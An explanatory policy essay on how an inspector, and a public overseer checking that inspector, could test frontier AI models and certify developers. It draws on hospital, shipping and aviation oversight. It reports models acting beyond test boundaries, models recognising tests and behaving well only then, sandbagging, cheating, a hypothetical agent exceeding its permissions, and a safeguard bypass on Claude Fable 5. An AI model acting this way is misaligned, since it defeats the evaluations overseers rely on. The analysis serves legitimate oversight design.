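A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether an agent can break into a computer. A safeguard test checks whether the developer's protections stop or detect such actions. The inspector needs both because a very capable model may be acceptable behind strong protections, and a weaker one may be dangerous without them.

Testing can itself cause harm. OpenAI (2026) reported in an August notice that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards, so the test environment has to contain the model without relying on those safeguards. Before the first run, someone who did not build the environment should try to find a way out of it.

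Besides training the model on leaked tasks, a developer could spoil the tests by allowing too little time or computing power. In August, OpenAI let the researchers use its models unusually heavily, and they estimate they used about $400,000 in free credits. METR accepted no payment for the work, but few inspectors could afford that much usage without the developer's help or a levy.

### What a number of runs can show

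After 3 failures in 100 runs, the range for the agent's true failure rate is about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. If the inspector found 30 failures in 1,000 runs, the range would narrow to about 2 to 4.3 percent.

Rare behaviour may not appear during an inspection. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
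|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An inspector who runs an agent 300 times would probably miss a behaviour that occurs about once in 1,000 tasks. Customers who gave the agent 10,000 tasks a day would encounter it about 10 times a day.

A clean result also leaves some risk. If an inspector sees no failures in *n* runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For example, 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent.

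These calculations assume that every run is an independent sample of the work customers will give the agent, which is rarely true. Variety among the tasks therefore matters more than repetition. Suppose only 1 task in 100 can trigger the dangerous behaviour, and does so in 1 run in 10. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but if the inspector reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 30 tasks 100 times each, the chance that any of those tasks can trigger the behaviour is about 26 percent.

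Test results are even less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. If a model recognised 90 percent of tests and behaved well in all those it recognised, bad behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 real tasks would occur once in 10,000 test runs. The chance of seeing it in 3,000 runs would fall from 95 percent to 26 percent. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the behaviour. The inspector cannot correct for this because it does not know what share of tests the model recognises.

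Inspectors can partly check whether a model is underperforming deliberately by reading its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped the organisation judge that this was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. This method depends on the model writing down its real reasons, which later models may not do.

Agents can also take on tasks that the available tests don't cover. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. An agent may now work for days. If each task takes a week and the inspector runs 100 copies of the agent at once, 3,000 runs will take 210 days, seven times as long as a 30-day review. In July, agents working together achieved things that none could have managed alone. Such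 group behaviour is even harder to sample, because a test with 1,200 agents provides only one observation of it.

Even with enough runs, the figure may depend on how the inspector counts results. METR found that its measurement of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain results. The inspector should therefore publish its counting rules before testing begins. It should also treat a failure as stronger evidence than a pass, because 3 failures prove that the agent can exceed its limits, while an absence of failures could have several explanations.

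### Reviewing internal use and incidents

Developers' staff often use a model long before customers do, sometimes with more permissions and weaker safeguards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says the four companies gave it more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in its previous evaluations. It recommends periodic outside assessments of this kind across the industry.

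METR wants developers to keep systematic logs of incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would ask what led the model to misbehave and how its training encouraged this.

A developer could make this step useless by recording an incident as a routine software fault, or by defining the inquiry so narrowly that it leaves out the cause. The number of incidents can also be in dispute. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest this allegation, but an inspector with the full log could count the incidents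 independently. The inspector should also sample ordinary fault reports for misclassified incidents.

In the invented case, the inspector would check whether the developer's own staff had used the overstepping agent. If they had used it for 20,000 tasks, then at a rate of 3 percent it would have overstepped about 600 times. If the developer's log recorded none, the likely explanations would be that the agent behaves better in ordinary use or that the developer's monitoring misses failures.

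### Draft findings, reply and decision

The inspector sends the draft to the developer to check for mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. Five days should be enough, and a developer that misses the deadline should lose its chance to correct the draft.

Negotiation can soften a draft even when nobody acts in bad faith. METR depends on good relationships with developers, and Wijk and colleagues admit that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their August report, though they stand by their conclusions. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An inspector with a legal right of access would have much less reason to worry about this, because the developer could not refuse the next visit.

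Voluntary evaluators can still publish unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. One of METR's criticisms was that a staff survey cited by Anthropic was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

The overseer should receive the draft at the same time as the developer, then the final version and the developer's reply, so that it could see any finding that disappeared during the negotiation. It would already have learned of the 3 failures on day 0, when it began deciding whether to hold the release.

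If the developer proposes a fix, the inspector has to test it. After the August pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had corrected all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this when they published. In the invented case, the developer tightens the agent's permissions, and the inspector tests the new version on 300 new tasks. Repeating the original 100 tasks would reveal little, because the developer has seen them and could have fixed only the failures they exposed.

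On day 22 the inspector can issue the certificate, restrict it to certain uses or refuse it. The overseer gets the full report and the raw results, and still makes its own decision about the release.

### Levels of assurance

Two inspectors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

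- AAL-1 relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers the properties of a particular system. It corresponds to the best current practice when they wrote in January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements. It also covers risks across the whole company, and is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
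- AAL-3 takes still less on trust and is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

METR's access at Anthropic looks like an attempt at AAL-2. OpenAI's November agreements seem closer to AAL-1 because their scope is narrow, although some include deep access to training records. These comparisons are rough, since neither company has claimed a level.

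A delegated inspector should aim for AAL-2 at every developer and state which level it reached on each subject. It might reach AAL-2 on staff vetting, where it can check the files, but only AAL-1 on training data that the developer would not fully disclose. Because nobody can yet achieve AAL-4, no inspector can honestly certify that the developer did not deceive it.

### What a certificate can say

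No inspector can truthfully certify that the agent is safe or that it will stay within its limits. It can report what it examined, what it found and what it could not check. Suppose the new version passes all 300 runs of the retest. An honest certificate might read:

> From day 11 to day 20, inspectors ran version 2 of the agent on 300 new tasks, with the permissions in Annex A. The agent never exceeded its written limits. The true failure rate on similar tasks could still be about 1 percent. In 12 runs, the agent appeared to recognise that it was being tested. The inspectors did not test groups of agents or tasks longer than eight hours. The assurance level is AAL-1 for the agent's behaviour and AAL-2 for the developer's incident records.

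This is less reassuring than a seal of approval, but a hospital or an insurer could use it. If the agent handled 10,000 tasks a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 100 oversteps a day, so a hospital might still limit the agent's access to patient records.

The expiry date should reflect how quickly the evidence goes out of date. Six months might suit findings about staff vetting and management, which change slowly. Three months would be better for the agent's behaviour, because better tests and new ways of misusing it will appear even if the developer changes nothing. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

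A developer may change its software several times a day, so treating every change as significant would be impractical. The certificate should list in advance which changes are significant.

| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| New weights, including any further training | It lapses until a full retest |
| New tools or wider permissions | It lapses for the affected uses |
| Weaker monitoring | The inspector suspends it and examines the change |
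| A serious incident, or proof of false records | The inspector suspends it at once |
| A new use, such as running the agent in groups | It does not cover that use |
| A correction to the wording of a menu | It stays in force, and the developer logs the change |

A developer could stay under these thresholds by making many small changes that together alter the agent's behaviour. To catch this, the inspector could automatically run a small set of secret tasks every week and suspend the certificate if the results shifted. The inspector should also publish the current status of every certificate, because a customer with an old copy would not otherwise know that it had lapsed.

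### Findings that must stay secret

Some findings would be dangerous to publish, such as a request that bypasses a model's safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations paper observes that an AI inspector will inevitably produce findings that are national security assets, which no FINRA examination has done. If secrecy dominates, the inspector could become an arm of the intelligence agencies without their legal protections. If the inspector avoids secret subjects altogether, dangerous capabilities may go unexamined, and the government could first learn of them from an adversary.

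One solution is to write different versions of the report for different readers. The overseer and officials with security clearances would receive the full report. The developer would receive what it needed to fix the problem, through employees with clearances. The public would receive the certificate and a summary that states where the inspector has withheld something. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division, with full reports going to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

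Public summaries vary widely in how much they disclose about omissions. The August report stated at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 for commercial reasons, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. After the pilot on OpenAI's monitoring, by contrast, the company received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark each conclusion that rests on private evidence, and a delegated inspector should always do so.

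Commercial secrets and national security secrets need separate procedures. The developer can ask to remove a trade secret, but the overseer should settle any dispute. Only a government official should classify a finding, and that official should give written reasons that another cleared official can review. Otherwise a developer could cite national security to hide an embarrassing result, or an official could cite it to protect a favoured company.

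Even a gap in a report can reveal something. If only one developer's certificate had a secret annex on biological weapons, readers would probably guess that the inspector had found something alarming. To prevent this, every developer's report could include such an annex, whether or not it contained anything alarming. If a finding was serious enough, the inspector would restrict or refuse the certificate without making the reason public.

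Finally, the inspector has to protect what it learns. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An industry inspector would be a bigger target, so it should keep most of the raw material in the locked room it controls at each developer and let the overseer's staff read it there.

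## Checking the industry inspector and taking functions back

Even if the overseer's staff can read everything in the inspector's locked rooms, they will see only what the inspector recorded. To find out what it missed, they need evidence from elsewhere. They could inspect the same developer again, track what goes wrong after the inspector approves something, or closely supervise the people who do the work. American hospitals, merchant ships and Boeing aircraft provide an example of each.

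### Inspecting hospitals twice

A hospital that wants payments from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, must meet federal health and safety conditions. State inspectors can check whether it does, but most hospitals hire a private accreditor instead, and the government "deems" accredited hospitals to meet the conditions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has approved nine accreditors. Together they survey more than 9,000 healthcare providers a year, according to CMS (2026). One of them, the Joint Commission, accredited about five-sixths of the deemed hospitals in 2021.

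For years CMS tested the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. They did a full inspection without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then counted the hospitals where the state inspectors found a serious deficiency, meaning a failure to meet an entire Medicare condition, and the accreditor had reported nothing comparable. The latest figures come from CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), and the last row is calculated from them.

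| Hospitals | Fiscal year 2019 | October 2019 to March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected again by the state | 99 | 40 |
| State found a serious deficiency | 48 | 19 |
| Accreditor had missed at least one | 42 | 18 |
| Official "disparity rate" | 42% | 45% |
| Misses as a share of deficient hospitals | 88% | 95% |

The official disparity rate divides the misses by all the hospitals in the sample, including those with no serious deficiencies, so it understates the share of deficient hospitals that accreditors miss. In a worked example from the federal regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, state inspectors visit 200 facilities and find 60 deficient, of which the accreditor had caught only 22. The accreditor's disparity rate is 19 percent, although it missed 63 percent of the deficient facilities.

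In another way, the rate is too harsh. If an accreditor reports five of a hospital's six serious deficiencies, the whole inspection still counts as a miss. In early 2020 the Joint Commission had a disparity rate of 100 percent at five psychiatric hospitals, even though it had found some of the same problems at all five.

Counting individual faults gives a fairer picture. State inspectors cited hospitals for sprinkler problems 165 times over the two periods, and the accreditors had missed 53 of those problems, about a third. Fire safety and other building faults explain much, but not all, of the overall rate. Accreditors missed serious building deficiencies at 27 percent of the hospitals in the sample and other serious health and safety deficiencies at 25 percent.

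The samples were small, partly because CMS and the states had limited money and staff. In 2019 state inspectors revisited only 3 percent of accredited hospitals. CMS publishes no rate for an accreditor with fewer than five revisits, and a rate based on a few more is still very uncertain. The accreditor DNV missed serious deficiencies at 6 of 9 hospitals in the later period, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 93 percent.

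### The dispute over re-inspection

CMS suspended the repeat inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Its *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a rule that takes effect in June 2027, replaces them with direct observation. Government observers will accompany the accreditor's team and note whether it examines every Medicare condition it should. If the team examines 75 of 100 required conditions, the "process disparity rate" is 25 percent. In a pilot that began in 2018, the rate averaged 10 percent across 11 hospital inspections.

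Most commenters on the plan wanted CMS to phase out or abandon repeat inspections. They objected to the burden of two full inspections within 60 days and pointed to a shortage of government inspectors. They also argued that the comparison is unreliable because a hospital can change between the two visits. The National Center for Health Research (NCHR), by contrast, considers high disparity rates a sign that accreditors miss serious problems. It also criticises accreditors for selling consulting services to the hospitals they accredit, a practice the new rule limits.

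The objection about timing has some merit, but it cannot easily explain rates above 40 percent. A hospital can get worse in 60 days, but a missing fire barrier was probably missing two months earlier. The delay can also make the accreditor look better, because a hospital may in that time repair a fault the accreditor overlooked.

Observing inspectors at work can show why they miss problems, which a repeat inspection can't. In the pilot, observers saw some accreditors stick to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more attention. Some relied on yes-or-no checklists, and some may have accepted a hospital's verbal assurance without checking it.

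But an inspector can examine everything on the list and still miss the fault, so a process rate of 10 percent is no reason to dismiss the 42 percent. Inspectors may also take more care when someone is watching. CMS told accreditors in advance which visits it would observe, so that both teams could enter the hospital together. CMS says it found no sign that accreditors sent their best people. The new rule requires surprise visits, though CMS admits scheduling problems may force it to be flexible.

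An AI overseer should therefore use observation to improve the industry inspector's methods, and keep some re-inspection to measure what the inspector misses. It should use its own staff for both where it can. CMS has hired two national organisations to do the observing, according to The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates*. Contractors make the programme easier to staff, but the agency's employees get less practice at inspecting.

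### Detention records for ships

The country that registers a ship, its flag state, has to certify that the ship is safe. Many flag states leave much of this work to classification societies, private organisations that shipowners pay. Inspectors in the ports the ship visits provide an independent check, because they can board foreign ships and detain unsafe ones.

The Paris MoU, a group of European and Canadian maritime authorities, coordinates these inspections. Its members carried out 16,474 in 2025 and detained ships 688 times, according to Human Rights at Sea. Paris MoU (2026) reported that the detention rate rose from 4.03 percent in 2024 to 4.18 percent in 2025, and that members banned 19 ships from their ports.

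The Paris MoU's annual report, *Port State Control* (2026), also ranks the classification societies. A society needs at least 60 inspections over three years to be ranked, and 31 qualified in 2025, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. Few of the 31 were in the lowest category.

The rankings count towards each ship's risk profile, which helps determine how often port inspectors board it. Using a society with a poor record can therefore delay a ship and cost its owner money. This gives shipowners a reason to avoid societies known for leniency, which partly corrects the conflict of interest seen in credit ratings.

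The ranking also allows for chance. Paris MoU (2025) explains that the ranking uses the same formula for societies as for flag states, and the list of flag states in Paris MoU (2026) shows the effect. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors detained ships from Palau in 60 of 517 inspections, or 12 percent, and ships from Tunisia in 5 of 31, or 16 percent. Palau is on the black list, but Tunisia is on the milder grey list despite its higher rate, because chance could more easily explain 5 detentions in 31 inspections.

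An AI overseer could similarly publish the incidents that followed each certificate. If the industry body inspected six developers every three months, it would carry out 72 inspections in three years, enough to meet the shipping minimum. But the inspections would all cover the same six companies, and no equivalent of port inspectors would examine the certified models thousands of times a year.

Serious incidents should also be rare, so a clean record would be weak evidence of good inspection. Even after an incident, the overseer would have to work out who was at fault. A ship's fire door may fail because the surveyor overlooked a defect or because the crew damaged it later. Similarly, an AI agent may misbehave because the inspector tested it badly or because the developer changed its permissions after the test. Incident records can help the overseer decide what to investigate, but they arrive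 too late to be the main test of an AI inspector.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Boeing has a unit of its own employees that represents the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and does certification work for it. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, according to ch-aviation. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave a false reading.

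*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee, criticised the pressure on these employees. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". Boeing also did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds.

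Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit and assign advisers who deal with them directly. Managers who interfere with a member's work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. Before the FAA delegates certification of a critical design feature, it must review the feature's underlying assumptions about how pilots will react.

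The staff of an AI industry inspector would need similar protection, because their own managers might want to soften a finding. The overseer should know who the inspectors are and talk to them without their managers present. Both the developer and the inspector should report dangerous test results to the overseer, so that it still learns of them if one fails to report.

According to FAA (2026), the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each aircraft, in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787, a larger aircraft with production faults. Boeing's unit kept its other work. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA then capped production at 38 MAX aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. The article also suggests that the accident led the FAA to take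 back certification, which conflicts with the FAA's dates.

The FAA returned the function gradually. From 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks issuing certificates for some of these aircraft, according to FAA (2025). After eight months of comparable findings on production quality, the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July 2026.

Alternating weeks made a good test because both teams judged aircraft from the same production system over the same period. But Boeing knew whose week it was, and the FAA's announcement gives no figures for the findings. The test also covered only the last step of production, so it would not reveal a design fault like the one in MCAS.

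### How many known defects a test needs

Suppose an industry inspector misses 20 percent of serious defects. The overseer inspects the same developers again and compares the results. If it knows of *n* serious defects, the chance that the inspector missed at least one is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That chance is 67 percent with 5 defects and 96 percent with 15.

That looks encouraging, but a single miss does not prove that an inspector is bad, because a much better inspector who misses only 5 percent of defects would often miss one too.

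| Known defects | At least one miss by an inspector who misses 20% | At least one miss by an inspector who misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 15 | 96% | 54% |
| 40 | Over 99% | 87% |

The overseer has to count misses to tell the two inspectors apart. For example, it could check each inspector's work against 40 known defects and fail any inspector who missed 5 or more. This rule would fail the worse inspector about 92 percent of the time and wrongly fail the better one about 5 percent.

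Collecting 40 known defects from six developers would take many years. State inspectors found a serious deficiency at about half the hospitals they revisited. If half of the six developers likewise had one serious defect each, repeating all six inspections every year would give the overseer 3 known defects a year. The overseer would need 5 years to collect 15 and more than 13 years to collect 40. By then the inspector would have different staff and would be testing very different models.

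The "known" defects also include only those that the overseer's own team found, so the calculation leaves out any problem that both teams miss.

### Substitutes for a large sample

One solution is to count records or test runs instead of companies. The overseer could visit all six developers, draw 200 fault reports at random from each and check how the inspector had classified them. If 3 percent of the 1,200 reports described a serious incident, the overseer would have 36 known cases in one year. This extends the repeat measurements used in Gujarat to a small industry.

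These 36 cases would provide less evidence than 36 unrelated ones. If one developer kept a confusing log, the inspector might misread six reports for the same reason. Success with fault reports would also be little evidence of how well the inspector makes harder judgements, such as whether managers overrule their safety staff.

The overseer could also plant defects for the inspector to find. It could arrange with a few people at a developer to insert a false entry in a copy of an incident log, leave a gap in a staff-vetting file or give the inspector a model trained to misbehave in certain situations. Planting two or three defects a year at each of six developers would total about 15.

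Anthropic researchers tried something similar for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, without its weights or training data. A planted defect can therefore test whether the inspector has enough access as well as whether it is competent.

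Planting defects should not weaken a safeguard that protects real users, so the altered model should stay in an isolated environment. The overseer should also keep a sealed, dated list of what it planted. Otherwise a developer caught with a real defect could claim it was part of a test. The defects must vary, because inspectors will learn to look for familiar ones. Planted defects may also be easier to find than real ones.

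The overseer could also send a second team to inspect the same developer independently, and use the overlap between the two teams' findings to estimate how many defects both missed. Suppose the industry team finds 8 serious defects and the overseer's team finds 10, with 5 found by both. The industry team caught 5 of the overseer's 10, which suggests that it finds about half of all defects. If its 8 findings are half the total, there are about 16 defects. Together the teams found 13 different defects, so about 3 remain undiscovered.

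Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. If both teams use the same tests, they will tend to find the obvious defects and miss the same subtle ones, and the estimate of total defects will be too low. The second team should therefore choose its own methods and include people with different training. CMS never compared the two teams' findings this way in its hospital re-inspections, because it treated the state inspectors' findings as correct and looked only for what the accreditor had missed.

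Parallel inspections are expensive, so the overseer might carry out one or two a year. In the meantime, it could cover every developer by re-testing records and planting defects.

### Four steps for taking a function back

Suppose the industry inspector reports that the AI agent from the invented case passed all 100 test runs, but the overseer runs the same tasks again and counts 3 failures. This does not prove that the inspector did anything wrong, because if the true failure rate is 3 percent, an inspector will see no failures in 100 runs about 5 percent of the time. The overseer should read the inspector's original logs. If it finds 3 failures there that the inspector recorded as passes, it needs a response that is stronger than a complaint but does not halt all inspections.

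The steps below are one possible design.

| Step | Trigger | What the overseer does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A serious miss that looks like an honest mistake | Requires a public plan of correction within 10 working days | The inspector passes a new test within three months |
| Conditions | A failed test after a warning, or several misses of the same kind | Observes inspections and approves each certificate before issue | Two rounds of inspection without a similar miss |
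| Partial withdrawal | Failure to meet the conditions, or concealment by one team | Takes over one task, or all inspections of one developer | Shared work with comparable results |
| Full withdrawal | Concealment by the inspector's leaders, or failures at several developers | Takes over all the work and appoints a successor | A new approval, with new leaders |

The warning follows the new hospital rule, under which an accreditor with an unacceptable score has 10 business days to submit a plan of correction. CMS will publish the plan after approving it. One critic objected that publication would expose accreditors to lawsuits and drive away customers. Losing customers over poor work is reasonable if those customers can go elsewhere, but developers assigned to one industry body could not.

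The overseer should be able to skip lesser penalties when misconduct is serious. An inspector that overlooked three failures may deserve a warning, but one that deleted the records of them should immediately lose the job of inspecting that developer.

Partial withdrawal can apply to a task or to a company. The FAA took back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates from Boeing but left the rest of the company's delegation in place, and Britain's audit regulator took back the registration of some firms. CMS can act on a single hospital. When state inspectors find a serious deficiency, the hospital loses its deemed status and comes under state supervision until it fixes the problem. This protects patients, but the hospital bears most of the consequences of its accreditor's mistake.

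When an AI overseer takes over the inspection of a developer, its decision on the developer's certificate should override the industry body's. A 2017 Wall Street Journal investigation described hospitals that kept their accreditation after CMS had removed them from Medicare over safety problems. Patients could easily have taken the accreditation as proof of good care.

Delegations should also expire. CMS approves an accreditor for at most six years and can choose a shorter term. In May 2022 it renewed its approval of the Joint Commission's hospital programme (CMS, 2022), but only until July 2025 (CMS, 2025). The FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years in May 2025. An expiry date forces the overseer to decide whether to renew a delegation that it could otherwise put off withdrawing indefinitely.

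### Whether the threat is credible

The government would find it hard to replace the Joint Commission. It accredited 2,922 hospitals in 2021, and an accreditation lasts up to three years. If state inspectors took over all of them on the same schedule, they would need to do about 970 full inspections a year. In 2019 they did 99 repeat inspections of accredited hospitals. They also made almost 3,500 visits to hospitals after complaints, so they had more staff than 99 inspections would require. But most of those visits were probably narrower than a full inspection. The next-largest accreditor, DNV, covered only 392 hospitals.

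CMS has acknowledged that disparity rates have been above an acceptable level for most types of facility since 2000, yet it kept renewing the Joint Commission's approval. CMS may have had good reasons to renew, but the Joint Commission could reasonably doubt that CMS would ever withdraw the approval.

The FAA's threat was more credible because its own inspectors could issue the certificates. But this work kept them from other tasks. When the FAA let Boeing issue some certificates again in 2025, it said its inspectors could now spend more time watching production. Taking a function back can therefore weaken supervision elsewhere unless the overseer has spare staff.

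An AI overseer with only five technical employees could read reports and issue warnings, but it could not replace the industry inspector anywhere, and the inspector's leaders would know this. The overseer would probably tolerate a great deal before resorting to full withdrawal if that meant six developers went without inspection or could not release anything for months.

The hypothetical industry body has 100 inspectors, or about 17 for each of six developers, so the overseer could take over the inspection of one developer with about 17 inspectors of its own. Taking over all six is mainly a problem of time, because the inspection in the earlier timetable lasted six weeks and a certificate for an agent's behaviour would last three months.

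With two teams of 17, the overseer could inspect two developers at a time and finish all six in 18 weeks, but some developers' certificates would expire before it reached them. With three teams, it would finish in 12 weeks, just within the three months. It would therefore need 51 inspectors, plus perhaps 9 people to maintain the tests and advise on releases. All 60 would have plenty of work in normal times.

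| Normal work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Re-testing part of every inspection | 18 |
| Parallel inspections and planted defects | 17 |
| Observing the industry's inspectors | 6 |
| Investigating incidents | 10 |
| Maintaining tests and advising on releases | 9 |
| **Total** | **60** |

At $1 million each, the overseer's 60 staff would cost $60 million a year, or 30 percent of the industry body's $200 million budget. That is a lot to spend on checking another body's work, and it weakens the argument that delegation saves the government money. A cheaper overseer with 26 people, made up of one team and the 9 support staff, could credibly threaten to take over the inspection of one developer at a time. That might be enough if a second licensed inspector could take on the others.

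The estimate is rough. Three teams would have no slack for illness or a difficult case, and 17 newcomers would work more slowly than inspectors who already knew the developer. Incident investigations would also suffer during a full takeover. But a government that employed hundreds of people to test models for weapons and cyber risks could lend some of them to the overseer, though they would need training to examine a developer's management and records.

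To make a takeover easier, the statute should give the overseer a current copy of the industry body's tests and records, the right to use its secure rooms and equipment, and the right to hire its staff without paying compensation. The levy for inspecting a developer should go to whoever inspects it. Without these rights, the overseer might have 51 capable inspectors who spend the first month waiting for access to computer systems.

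The overseer should also practise inspecting without the industry body's help. Once a year, one of its teams could inspect a developer from start to finish on its own. This rehearsal would reveal missing tools or access before an emergency. The overseer could compare the results with those of the industry body's own inspection, so the rehearsal would count as one of the year's parallel inspections.

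## The frontier developers' joint bodies and plans

In early December 2026, no industry body had a legal right to inspect frontier developers, and no public overseer was ready to replace such a body. The developers had one joint organisation, a plan for another and a set of promises to the White House.

| Body or plan | Date | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founded July 2023 | Operating, without power to inspect or punish |
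| Demis Hassabis's standards body | Proposed 14 July 2026 | A proposal that developers are adapting |
| Regulator reporting to the SEC | In the news from July 2026 | Stalled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | In the news from September 2026 | Planned, with no confirmed launch |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |

### The Frontier Model Forum

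Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, to work on AI safety and common standards. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In July 2026 TechCentral described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the forum.

The Forum publishes technical guidance, for example on safety frameworks, and supports a fund for outside research. Its work closest to inspection is an information-sharing agreement, which it announced in March 2025 after all its members had signed it. The agreement covers flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities that developers discover.

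If the developer of the overstepping agent were a member, it could use the agreement to warn the other members, who might then check their own agents for the same fault. But the Forum could not have found the 3 failures itself, because it has no right to examine a member's models or records. It also could not fine the developer or delay the release. It could perhaps end the company's membership, but a company can build frontier models without being a member, as xAI has done.

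### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger body on 14 July 2026 in an essay on X, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would test models for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and biology, and for deception or other risks from agents. The review would take place up to 30 days before release, and would be voluntary at first and later a condition of entering the US market.

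Independent technical experts would hold most of the board's seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Claims Journal reported that government agencies and the US National Laboratories would help design the tests. Their help could provide some of the secret expertise that a private body lacks.

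The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, although Musk called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, warned that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to be doing something.

The voluntary stage would rely partly on prestige. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would show that a lab matters. That prestige might attract a company that expects to do well, but one that knows its agent fails 3 runs in 100 has a reason not to volunteer.

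The rules would cover every frontier model from any country, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. TechCentral points out that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Exclusion from the US market would hurt a company that sells access there, but it would matter less to one that publishes its weights, because Americans could still download them and nobody can recall a published model.

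The June export controls on Anthropic were one reason for the proposal. According to TechCentral, the events leading to the controls began when Amazon researchers got past a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 after its launch. By Anthropic's account, the researchers only asked the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic said that less capable models from its rivals could do the same.

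Under Hassabis's plan, the developer would repair such a flaw through an agreed process instead of receiving a sudden government order. It is less clear whether a 30-day review would have caught the flaw before release, because the request looked like ordinary programming work and testers searching for obvious misuse could have missed it.

### The plan for a regulator under the SEC

Within a week of the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version in Claims Journal, the plan was meant to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by inconsistent government decisions. It would give both industries a larger role in setting safety standards.

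The plan was still at an early stage. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear which tests the regulator would require and who would pay for them.

The White House also drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, probably based on a version of this plan, but Trump never signed it. Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have lost interest after the two executives objected.

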